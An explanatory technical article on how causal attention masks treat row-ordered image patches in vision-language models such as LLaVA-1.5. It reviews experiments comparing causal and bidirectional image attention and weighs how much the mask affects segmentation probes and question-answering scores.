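# Causal attention over row-ordered image patches in vision-language models

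## How an image becomes a row-ordered sequence under a causal mask

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images together with text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Most of these models join two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A language model, the decoder, then reads that list in one sequence with the text and writes the reply token by token. (A token is one item of the sequence; for text, a word or part of a word.)

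Decoders were designed for text and use a causal mask, which lets each token attend to (draw information from) itself and earlier tokens, but not later ones. This suits text because a model learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word. An image has no natural first or last part, so the designers of a vision-language model have to choose an order for the image patches. Most choose raster order, which runs left to right within each row and takes the rows from top to bottom. In the decoder, each patch can therefore draw on more of the image than the one before it, from only itself at the top left to the whole image at the bottom right.

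Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation these models need, argues that the mask breaks up spatial relations along an arbitrary line and deprives early parts of the image of context from their surroundings. An obvious reply is that the vision encoder has usually let all parts of the image exchange information before the decoder starts. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, accept this but argue that it makes the mask a problem, because a one-way decoder conflicts with the two-way context that the encoder has built into the image's vectors. Judging between these positions requires a fairly exact account of how the model processes an image.

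### From pixels to 576 image tokens

LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a convenient model to follow because its parts are simple and many controlled experiments build on it. It is old and small by current standards, but researchers still use it as a test model. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), for example, uses it to study which image tokens a model can discard. LLaVA-1.5's general layout is still in use too. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model on the recent Qwen3.5 backbone that also flattens a grid of patch vectors, projects them to the decoder's width and feeds them to an autoregressive decoder, which generates text one token at a time. The main addition is a step that merges neighbouring patches, so that one image token represents a small block of them.

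The first step is cutting. The method comes from the Vision Transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who treated small squares of an image, called patches, the way a language model treats words. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and patches of 14 × 14, so the grid has 24 rows and 24 columns and N = 576. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into one vector, and the encoder adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks the patch's place in the grid.

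The 576 vectors then pass through the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses the one from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It has 24 layers, and each layer performs self-attention. Three learned matrices turn the vector of every token i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The match between the query of one token and the key of another decides how much of the second token's value flows into the first:

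$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, a_ij is the attention weight of token i on token j, and o_i is the output for token i. The exponentials and the division, together called softmax, make each token's weights positive and sum to one. In the encoder, the sums run over all patches, so the output for a patch of sky at the top of a photograph can include information from a patch of beach at the bottom from the first layer on.

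Row order does no harm in the encoder. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, prove that full self-attention is permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the input vectors puts the outputs in the same shuffled order but doesn't otherwise change them. A patch's location is encoded only in its position embedding, which moves with the patch. Order starts to matter when attention is restricted or depends on a token's index in the sequence, and both are true in the decoder.

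The projector is a small two-layer network between the encoder and decoder. It converts each encoder vector to the width of the decoder's word vectors, and the resulting vectors are the image tokens. In the larger LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector converts a 576 × 1,024 table of numbers into a 576 × 5,120 table. It processes each vector separately, so no information passes between patches at this stage.

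The decoder is Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA 2. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Vicuna learned to process text under a causal mask before LLaVA's training introduced images. That training first fits the projector on 558,000 captioned images while the decoder stays frozen, then tunes the projector and decoder on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The encoder stays frozen throughout, so training never adapts its vectors to what the decoder can use.

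### What each patch can see

Number the rows r and the columns c from 0 to 23. Raster order gives the patch in row r and column c the index

$$k = 24r + c$$

The top-left patch is number 0, the top-right patch 23, the first patch of the second row 24 and the bottom-right patch 575. Plain LLaVA-1.5 puts no separator token between rows. Liu and colleagues added a special token at the end of each row only in a high-resolution variant, LLaVA-1.5-HD, where the shape of the grid changes from image to image. In the plain model, the decoder has to learn that patches 23 and 24, which are neighbours in the sequence, lie at opposite edges of the picture.

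The causal mask enters as a table M that the decoder adds to the scores before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

Since exp(−∞) is zero, a later token gets an attention weight of exactly zero. In this literature, token i "sees" token j if the mask allows i to attend to j.

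Patch k can therefore attend to k + 1 patches, including itself. The first patch attends to 1 of 576 and the last to all 576. The average is (1 + 576)/2 = 288.5, so the mask removes just under half of all patch-to-patch connections. The loss varies far more between rows than between columns. Patches in the top row attend to 12.5 patches on average and those in the bottom row to 564.5, while the averages for the leftmost and rightmost columns are 277 and 300.

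The patch in row 10 and column 12, near the centre, has index 252. It can attend to the ten full rows above it and 13 patches in its own row, including itself, for a total of 253. These include the patch on its left (251) and the one directly above it (228), which is 24 positions earlier in the sequence. It cannot attend to the patch on its right (253) or the one below it (276), and the same is true for every patch in the grid. If the outline of a cup crosses from one patch into the next, only the later patch can attend to both parts in the decoder.

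### Why more layers do not help

Under a causal mask, a patch receives no information from patches later in the sequence, however many layers the model has. In many other networks, adding layers widens the view. For example, a unit in the first layer of a convolutional network takes input from a few neighbouring pixels, but after enough layers a unit's input covers the whole image.

However many layers the model has, the state of each token depends only on inputs at its own position or earlier. This is true at the input, where each token contains only itself. If it is true after one layer, it is also true after the next, because attention computes the new state of token i from the states of tokens up to i, which depend only on inputs up to i, and the layer's other operations treat each token separately. Information can pass through several tokens as it moves through the layers, but it can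 never reach a position earlier than the one where it started.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of how information spreads through vision-language models, expresses the same fact in terms of derivatives. The Jacobian, the table of derivatives describing how the final state at position q responds to an earlier layer's state at position p, is zero whenever q comes before p. The study drops this condition when it traces effects back to patches inside the encoder, since encoder patches and decoder tokens belong to different sequences. In LLaVA, changing an image token late in the decoder's sequence cannot affect the first image token, but changing the pixels at the bottom right of the photograph can, because the encoder carries that change to the first patch before the decoder begins.

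Later tokens still benefit from depth. Patch 575 and the text that follows it can attend to the earlier patches at every layer, and the representations of those patches are more processed at each one.

### Text on either side of the image

The position of the text also affects what an image token can attend to. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) explains that LLaVA-1.5 places the system prompt (general instructions to the model) before the image and the user's question after it. The first patch can therefore attend only to the system prompt and itself, while every token of the question and answer can attend to all 576 patches. The patches receive no information from the text that follows them.

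Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested whether the prompt affects image-token states in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They kept the image, swapped the prompt after it for another of the same padded length, and recorded the largest change in any image token's state. The change was exactly 0.0 at every layer. When the prompt came before the image, deep image-token states changed by up to 155.7 on the same measure. In the usual layout, with the image first, a decoder therefore processes a photograph identically whether the user then asks about the dog or the licence plate, and any selection has to happen when later tokens attend to the patches.

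*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting the question before the image shifted the patch states towards what the question was about, but reduced accuracy in four of the five models tested. On NaturalBench, a visual question answering benchmark that counts a group of questions as correct only if every answer in it is right, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of groups right with the question last and 27.0% with the question first. Accuracy fell because the position that produces the answer attended less to the question when hundreds of image tokens lay between them. Its peak attention to the question was less than half what it was with the question last.

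The same paper describes working around the mask, without changing the model, by showing the image twice. Each patch in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, but reading the prompt takes almost four times as much attention computation. Compared with repeating only the question, adding the second image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's NaturalBench score from 35.0% to 37.4%. Gemma-3-27B, whose decoder already lets patches attend to each other in both directions, improved only from 25.3% to 25.5%, as expected if Qwen's gain came from the wider view. But on Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, Gemma gained 6.5 points from the second image and Qwen only 2.8. Repeating the image evidently helps for other reasons as well, so these gains are a poor measure of how much the mask alone lowers scores.

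### Three masks on a 3×3 image

Changing the mask is the more direct test, and researchers have two main alternatives to the causal one. They are easiest to compare on an image of nine patches:

```
0 1 2
3 4 5
6 7 8
```

In the diagrams below, S is a system-prompt token, Q is a question token, and A and B are the first two answer tokens. Each row represents one token. An x marks a token it can attend to, and a dot marks one it can't.

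```
    causal           bidirectional    prefix-LM
                     image attention

    S012345678QAB    S012345678QAB    S012345678QAB
S   x............    x............    xxxxxxxxxxx..
0   xx...........    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
1   xxx..........    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
2   xxxx.........    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
3   xxxxx........    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
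4   xxxxxx.......    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
5   xxxxxxx......    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
6   xxxxxxxx.....    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
7   xxxxxxxxx....    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
8   xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxx...    xxxxxxxxxxx..
Q   xxxxxxxxxxx..    xxxxxxxxxxx..    xxxxxxxxxxx..
A   xxxxxxxxxxxx.    xxxxxxxxxxxx.    xxxxxxxxxxxx.
B   xxxxxxxxxxxxx    xxxxxxxxxxxxx    xxxxxxxxxxxxx
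```

Under the causal mask the centre patch, number 4, sees patches 0 to 4 and misses its neighbours 5 and 7. Bidirectional image attention fills in the square where patches meet patches and changes nothing else. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, write the rule as a condition for a query at position q to see a key at position k, where 𝓘 is the set of image positions:

$$(q \in \mathcal{I} \;\text{and}\; k \in \mathcal{I}) \quad\text{or}\quad k \le q$$

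The prefix-LM mask goes further, allowing attention in both directions over the whole input, including the system prompt and question, and staying causal only for the text that the model generates. PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google, uses this mask. Because it lets image patches attend to both the rest of the image and the question, either could explain a rise in accuracy in an experiment. Pei and colleagues separate the two effects with a variant in which image tokens can attend to later text but not to later image tokens.

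All three masks treat answer tokens the same way, letting each one attend to the full image. The choice of mask can therefore change only what the image tokens contain and, under prefix-LM, what the other input tokens contain.

### Position encoding and distance

A mask fixes which tokens are visible. It does not tell the decoder how far apart they are, and for that LLaVA's decoder uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed for text. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position m:

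$$R_m = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

The attention score multiplies a rotated query at position m with a rotated key at position n. Rotating one vector by mθ and the other by nθ has the same effect on their product as rotating only one of them by the difference:

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

The attention score depends only on the content of the two tokens and their relative position n − m. A longer system prompt shifts all the patches equally, so the distances between them don't change. Each pair of numbers in the query and key vectors rotates at its own speed, usually θ_i = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d) for the i-th pair. With this choice, the first pair rotates by one radian per position, and each later pair rotates more slowly.

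Relative position is a natural measure of distance in text, but it distorts distances in a grid. The patch to the left of patch 252 is at distance 1 and the patch above it is at distance 24, although both share an edge of the same length with it in the photograph. At distance 24, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions in RoPE has completed almost four turns. The distance between patches and text varies even more. The first text token after the image is 1 position from the last patch and 576 from the first. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* that RoPE weakens attention over such distances.

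RoPE and the causal mask are separate mechanisms. Removing the mask between image patches lets them attend to each other in both directions, but RoPE still makes the decoder's attention scores depend on the distance between patches in raster order. The decoder therefore remains sensitive to row order, unlike the encoder.

### Three influences on one image token

When a model does worse on something at the top of an image, then, the cause could be what the patches there may see, how far away they count as being, or what the encoder had put into them beforehand. In the standard layout the first two are hard to tell apart, as a few patches show:

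| Patch | Index k | Patches it sees in the decoder | Distance to the first text token after the image | Patches it saw in the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | 576 | 576 |
| Top right | 23 | 24 | 553 | 576 |
| Row 10, column 12 | 252 | 253 | 324 | 576 |
| Bottom left | 552 | 553 | 24 | 576 |
| Bottom right | 575 | 576 | 1 | 576 |

The third and fourth columns add up to 577 for every patch, so a patch that can attend to one fewer patch is also one position farther from the question. Comparing image positions in an unmodified LLaVA therefore cannot separate the effects of the two, no matter how many images the experiment includes. To separate them, an experimenter has to lift the mask and keep the position numbers, or renumber the positions and keep the mask. Reversing the patch order does not work because it changes both the number of visible patches and the distance to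 the question. Some newer models remove this fixed relation by design with multimodal rotary encoding (M-RoPE), which gives each image token separate time, height and width positions.

The last column is constant because all 576 patches can attend to each other throughout the encoder. This is the best argument that the mask is harmless, since the first image token may well enter the decoder with some record of the whole scene. But CLIP was trained to match whole images with captions, which doesn't require the vector of a sky patch to hold the details of the beach. The encoder also runs without access to the question or the decoder's knowledge of language. How much context an image token carries therefore needs to be measured, and it may differ between encoders.

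It also depends on how a model handles large images. LLaVA-1.5-HD cuts a large image into tiles and encodes each one separately. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor, does the same and passes up to five groups of 576 tokens to the decoder. Patches from different tiles can therefore exchange information only in the decoder, where the causal mask applies in full. Liu and colleagues added a shrunken copy of the full image to supply the missing overview, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 31.9 to 35.1. The gain shows that separately encoded tiles lack context the model can use, but not how much of that context a two-way decoder would have supplied.

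## Letting image patches see each other: LLaVA with the mask lifted

Lifting the causal mask without changing the position numbers separates the mask's effect from the effect of each patch's distance to the question. Wu and colleagues trained models with bidirectional image attention, so the decoder could learn to use the extra connections. Pei and colleagues changed the mask in finished models that had only ever used the causal one. This takes much less compute, but it makes any benefit of the wider view hard to separate from the effect of running the decoder in a way it never ran in training.

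### Six models and a test of what each patch encodes

Wu and colleagues used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to train six models, a causal and a bidirectional version for each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). All six used Vicuna-7B as the decoder. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. CLIP and DINOv2 produce 576 patches, while SigLIP takes a slightly larger image and produces 729, in a 27 × 27 grid. Each model kept the same mask through both training stages, and the two models in a pair shared all other settings and the same data. Any difference between them therefore reflects the effect of the mask over the whole of training, plus random variation between training runs.

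Wu and colleagues tested the models on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as wall, sky or bed. The main dataset was ADE20K, which has indoor and outdoor scenes labelled with 150 classes. They froze each model and trained a separate linear probe on the patch vectors from each layer, using the same procedure every time. Each probe was a single linear layer that turned the vector of one patch into 150 class scores. They arranged the scores in the image's patch grid, enlarged the grid to full size by interpolation and compared the result with the labels.

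A probe this simple processes each patch separately, so it can't use a patch's surroundings to work out what the patch shows. If it labels a patch of ceiling correctly, that patch's vector must already contain the information in an easily readable form.

The main score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class c, let P_c be the set of pixels that the probe assigns to the class and G_c the set that truly belongs to it. With K classes,

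$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{|P_c \cap G_c|}{|P_c \cup G_c|}$$

Suppose a bed covers 100 pixels and the probe labels 100 pixels as bed, but only 50 of those labels are right. The two sets share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the score for that class is 33%. Rare classes count as much as common ones, whereas pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels labeled correctly, depends more on large areas such as walls and sky.

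### A drop at the projector and a recovery in the decoder

The probes gave these mIoU scores on ADE20K, in percent:

| Encoder | Decoder mask | Encoder output | Projector output | Best decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Causal | 34.38 | 33.22 | 40.74 |
| CLIP | Bidirectional | 34.38 | 32.68 | 41.16 |
| DINOv2 | Causal | 45.58 | 42.90 | 44.50 |
| DINOv2 | Bidirectional | 45.58 | 40.47 | 44.82 |
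| SigLIP | Causal | 38.70 | 31.44 | 35.39 |
| SigLIP | Bidirectional | 38.70 | 32.39 | 41.26 |

In every model the score falls at the projector, by about 1 point for CLIP and 7 for SigLIP under the causal mask. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to fitting image vectors into a space built for words. The information may still be there, but in a form that a linear probe misses.

The score then climbs steeply in the early decoder layers and levels off in the middle and late ones. With CLIP, the decoder's image tokens end up scoring more than 6 points higher on segmentation than the encoder's output. That comparison slightly favours the decoder, whose vectors are longer and give the probe more weights to fit. But the projector's output vectors are as long as the decoder's, so probe size can't explain the 7.5-point climb from projector to decoder. The recovery also appears on two other datasets,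 Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, and in two other models, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL.

This result is surprising for a network that first learned to process text. It also makes the mask more important than it would be if the decoder merely passed image tokens along. If the decoder improves image tokens by moving information between patches, a mask that blocks half of the connections might limit the improvement. But each decoder layer also processes every token separately, and the recovery could come from this step making a patch's class easier to read without information from its neighbours.

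### Cutting the connections between patches

Wu and colleagues tested this with attention knockouts, which cut chosen attention connections and leave the rest of the computation alone. They selected images with a typical confusion, such as an indoor scene in which the probe labelled patches of ceiling as sky. They then picked one of the two labels and blocked every image token from attending to patches with that label, in every decoder layer. Those patches could still attend to the others.

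Blocking the patches labelled "sky" made the mistakes disappear in earlier layers and left fewer at the end than in the unmodified model. Blocking the patches labelled "ceiling" made the mistakes last longer, and more of them remained at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that correctly classified patches act as "semantic anchors", whose information pulls misclassified neighbours towards the right class, while misclassified patches reinforce each other.

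To check that this held beyond a few images, they counted the patches wrongly labelled sky, ceiling or grass at the start of the decoder and tracked the share that remained after each layer. All three classes showed the same pattern. Blocking the correct class sometimes left more mistakes than at the start.

Since the two interventions have opposite effects, general damage from cutting connections can't explain both. But they may remove very different amounts of the image. A ceiling usually covers more patches than the few mistaken for sky, and the experiment had no control that blocked equal numbers of randomly chosen patches. The knockouts also act on all layers at once, so they don't show where in the decoder the correction happens.

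The causal mask is like a permanent knockout of each patch's attention to all patches later in raster order. If the decoder receives a mistaken ceiling patch at the top left, later patches that could correct it cannot influence it in the decoder. The mask should therefore do the most harm to the first few patches, which have few or no earlier patches to correct them.

### Context starvation

The per-patch results for the two CLIP models match this prediction. At patch 0, in the top-left corner, the probe's pixel accuracy was 61.95% under the causal mask and 76.30% under bidirectional image attention, a gain of 14.35 points. The gain fell to 10.82 points at patch 1 and 8.62 at patch 2, and it kept shrinking over the first 50 patches, about two rows of the grid. After that, the two models' representations were comparable. Wu and colleagues call the lack of image context at early tokens "context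 starvation."

Corners differ from the rest of a photograph in what they show and how hard it is to classify, but comparing the two models at the same patch cancels this out. Position encoding largely cancels out too, since patch 0 has the same position number and the same distance to the question in both models. Chance differences between two training runs are unlikely to produce a gap that is largest at the first patch and shrinks with each later one.

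This result suggests that the mask does harm even when the encoder is two-way. Patch 0 had already attended to all 576 patches in every layer of CLIP, yet attending to them again in the decoder still improved its vector a great deal. The same result also limits how much the mask can matter, because patch 50 can attend to only 51 of the 576 patches and that seems to be nearly enough. The mask removes about half of all connections between patches, but most of these evidently add little to what the encoder and the earlier patches already supply.

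The overall scores barely move because the first few patches cover so little of the image. Patch 0 covers 1/576 of it, so a gain of 14.35 points there raises average pixel accuracy by 0.025 points. The first three patches together add 0.06 points. Peak mIoU, the score at the best decoder layer, rises by 0.42 for CLIP and 0.32 for DINOv2.

Gains that small could easily be chance. The projector comes before the decoder, so neither mask acts on it, yet the projector scores of the two models in each pair differ by 0.54 points for CLIP, 2.43 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for SigLIP. Part of this difference comes from training the projectors with different decoder masks, and part from ordinary variation between runs. The CLIP and DINOv2 pairs differ more at the projector than at their best decoder layers.

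The lack of context in early patches can't explain most of SigLIP's improvement. Under the causal mask, its score peaks at 35.39 in layer 12 and then declines, while under bidirectional image attention it keeps rising to 41.26 at layer 32, the last one. Even if each of the first 50 patches gained as much as patch 0 did with CLIP, average pixel accuracy over 729 patches would rise by only about 1 point, far less than the gap of almost 6. Either SigLIP's vectors need two-way attention across the whole image, or something went differently in one of the two training runs. The causal SigLIP model answered questions well, so its training didn't fail altogether. But one run of each kind isn't enough to determine why CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained in similar ways, respond so differently.

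### Better patches, mixed answers

Better image tokens are useful in practice only if they lead to better answers. Wu and colleagues ran the six models on nine standard question-answering tests. Each cell gives the causal score, then the bidirectional one:

| Test | CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.6 → 62.7 | 62.1 → 60.5 | 61.1 → 62.1 |
| MMBench | 66.4 → 65.5 | 57.7 → 55.3 | 63.7 → 66.9 |
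| MME, perception (points) | 1483 → 1538 | 1304 → 1247 | 1414 → 1402 |
| MME, cognition (points) | 284 → 288 | 324 → 326 | 275 → 298 |
| MMMU | 35.3 → 36.2 | 34.6 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 34.9 |
| POPE | 86.8 → 86.9 | 87.2 → 85.1 | 84.4 → 84.8 |
| ScienceQA | 68.7 → 69.7 | 66.1 → 66.3 | 70.4 → 70.7 |
| TextVQA | 46.9 → 47.0 | 14.0 → 13.7 | 50.2 → 53.6 |
| VizWiz | 56.0 → 57.5 | 51.4 → 45.8 | 58.2 → 53.3 |

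CLIP improves on eight tests, mostly by a point or less. SigLIP improves on seven, gaining more than 3 points on MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. DINOv2 gets worse on seven. The largest losses are on VizWiz, which consists of questions blind people asked about photographs they had taken. DINOv2 loses 5.6 points there and SigLIP 4.9, while CLIP gains 1.5. Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off as favourable for the encoders trained with text and DINOv2's losses as minor, which understates the losses on VizWiz.

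CLIP's gain on ScienceQA's image subset is exactly 1 point, which could be due to the choice of test questions. The subset has 2,017 questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a score near 69%, this sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1 point. Running both models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but not all of it.

Scores also vary from one training run to the next. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of how image tokens pass through a decoder, reports three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the test. All three runs used the same data order, so the full variation is probably larger. If the standard deviation for single runs is 1.1 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation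 of about 1.6. An older study of smaller models, *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), repeated each fine-tuning ten times and found that the best and worst scores often differed by a point or more.

By that measure, nearly all of CLIP's changes could be chance, but the VizWiz losses probably aren't, and their cause is unclear. Many VizWiz photographs are blurred or badly lit, and some questions don't match the picture, so a change in how readily a model answers could shift the score by several points even if it encodes images just as well.

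Trained comparisons outside LLaVA have also found small effects. *Molmo2* (2026), which describes a family of open video models, includes an experiment with 4-billion-parameter models trained on video. Removing bidirectional attention lowered average question-answering accuracy from 64.8% to 64.4% and a score for the accuracy and completeness of captions from 39.5 to 38.5. (LLaViT, the model in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), also trains with bidirectional attention among image tokens.)

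### Switching the mask in a finished model

Pei and colleagues changed only the attention mask in released LLaVA models, with no further training. They tried three alternatives, all of which keep attention causal for text tokens. The visual-to-visual mask lets image tokens attend to later image tokens (bidirectional image attention). The visual-to-text mask lets them attend to later text tokens but not later image tokens, and the full mask lets them attend to both.

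The tests come from MileBench, a collection of tasks that mostly involve several images, such as finding what changed between two pictures or predicting an action from a series of frames. LLaVA's encoder processes each image separately, so a patch in the first picture can receive information from the second only if the visual-to-visual mask is lifted. The experiments therefore test more than whether patches of one image need to attend to each other again after the encoder.

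The gains were mostly small. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, as percentages of correct answers unless marked otherwise. The last column is for a variant that needs less compute, explained below.

| Task | Causal | Visual-to-visual | Visual-to-text | Visual-to-visual, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual relation expression (ROUGE-L) | 16.6 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| Visual change captioning (ROUGE-L) | 16.2 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
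| State change | 30.0 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Moving attribute | 49.0 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Textbook questions | 32.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Document questions | 45.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

ROUGE-L scores a generated text by the longest series of words it shares, in the same order, with a reference text. In their discussion of visual relation expression, Pei and colleagues credit the visual-to-visual mask with raising ROUGE-L from 16.6 to 18.1. In their full results, however, that mask scores 17.7 and the visual-to-text mask scores 18.1, so the gain from letting image tokens attend to each other is probably 1.1 points.

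Most tasks have only 200 questions, so one answer is worth half a point. The gain on state change, from 30.0% to 32.5%, is a net five answers. Even if only five answers changed, all from wrong to right, chance alone would move all five in the same direction one time in 16. More answers probably changed, some for the worse, which would weaken the evidence further. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, makes the general point that the choice of test items is the main source of uncertainty in such scores, and that repeating a run on the same items can't measure it.

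Totals across tasks are slightly more informative. Over the eleven tasks that count correct answers, the visual-to-visual mask gave the 7-billion-parameter model 29 more correct answers out of 2,200, 13 of them on textbook questions. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 12. On questions about text in book covers, the larger model's accuracy fell by the same amount, from 45.5% to 41.5%, under all three masks and all three of their pooled versions. A mask that exposes only later images and one that exposes only later text are unlikely to do the same harm through what they reveal. All the variants probably disturb the model in some common way, which could also produce gains.

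### The pooling shortcut

Lifting the mask slowed generation in Pei and colleagues' implementation, so they designed a shortcut that keeps the causal mask. For each image token i, it computes the attention scores that the token would give to later tokens if the mask allowed it. It slides a window over those scores, takes the highest score in each window and adds the results together. The sum then goes onto the token's score for the first position in the sequence. If b_ij is the score of token i for token j, and w is the width of the window,

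$$b'_{i1} = b_{i1} + \sum_{s}\ \max_{0 \le t < w}\ b_{i,\,i+s+t}$$

where s runs over the windows after i. All other scores remain as they were. Pei and colleagues chose the first position because it is often an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever the query is. With the shortcut, generating a token took 26.4 milliseconds, compared with 64.1 under the visual-to-visual mask. (The slowdown is probably specific to their code, since an answer token attends to the same earlier tokens under either mask.)

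The paper describes the method as compressing later context into an earlier token, but the formula doesn't carry that context over. A token's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and with the causal mask in place, the sum includes no later token. The scores of later tokens affect only how much weight the first token receives. If a patch strongly matches something later in the image, that weight can reflect that a match exists, but not what the matching patch contains.

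The shortcut is a useful control, although Pei and colleagues did not intend it as one, because gains that remain under pooling don't require the content of later patches. The largest gain, on textbook questions, remains in full, with a score of 38.5%. The visual-to-text mask produces the same score without any access to later image tokens. The gains on state change and moving attribute almost disappear under both pooling and this mask. Both tasks involve following objects across frames, so information from later images could plausibly help. These two gains are the best evidence in these experiments that image tokens benefited from attending to each other, but each amounts to a net five answers.

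### Attention in a direction the decoder never learned

A decoder's attention scores depend on relative position, and training with a causal mask never shapes the scores for later tokens. Lifting the mask brings those scores into use. Patch 0, which normally divides its attention between itself and the system prompt, now also spreads it over the 575 later patches. Each layer passes its altered output to the next, so the changes can accumulate.

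On ALFRED, a benchmark of instructions for household tasks, Pei and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L score of 15.29 with the standard mask and 15.55 with the mask lifted for image tokens. When they lifted it for text tokens, the score fell to 0.11. They infer that text needs the causal mask and images don't. But the drop shows how badly a decoder can fail with a mask it wasn't trained on, not that two-way attention is wrong for a text prompt. PaliGemma, whose prefix-LM mask allows two-way attention throughout the prompt, works well because it was trained with that mask.

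The visual-to-visual mask can also reduce accuracy. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, applied it to the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, again without training. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 48.9% on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on CountBench, a counting test. They suggest that the mask changes the distribution of attention too much. They ran the comparison to show their own method's advantage, so they had little reason to tune the competing mask. Their method blocks text tokens from attending to irrelevant patches. Still, losses of 6 to 7 points are much larger than most of the gains on MileBench.

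The number of images in the task may explain part of the difference. Lifting the mask provides information that the encoder could not when there are several images, but the encoder has already supplied most of it when there is only one, and the disturbance remains. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but neither group tested it.

A third experiment removed the mask without letting the change affect what the image tokens contain. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, developed a way to speed up LLaVA by discarding image tokens at several points in the model. Their method ranks each image token by the average attention that it receives from the others:

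$$S_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

Here n is the number of image tokens and a_ij is the attention of token i to token j. Under the causal mask, this average isn't fair to all positions. The first patch can receive attention from every patch, the last only from itself. Xu and colleagues therefore compared their usual ranking with one that ignores the mask. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the pruned LLaVA-1.5 kept the following percentages of its original performance:

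| Image tokens kept, out of 576 | Causal ranking | Ranking without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 98.76 | 98.30 |
| 128 | 97.80 | 97.97 |
| 64 | 95.22 | 95.63 |
| 32 | 91.46 | 91.49 |

Removing the mask made almost no difference. It lowered performance by half a point with 192 tokens and raised it by up to 0.4 points with fewer. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that causal masking can be safely removed for images, but their test supports a narrower conclusion, because the mask-free scores decided only which tokens to keep and the model still processed those tokens causally. The ranking also had limited influence, since the method discards many tokens at the encoder's output and merges the rejected ones instead of deleting them. The experiment does suggest that attention scores in the untrained direction are not random. If they were, a ranking that relied on them for half of its entries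 would probably have chosen worse tokens.

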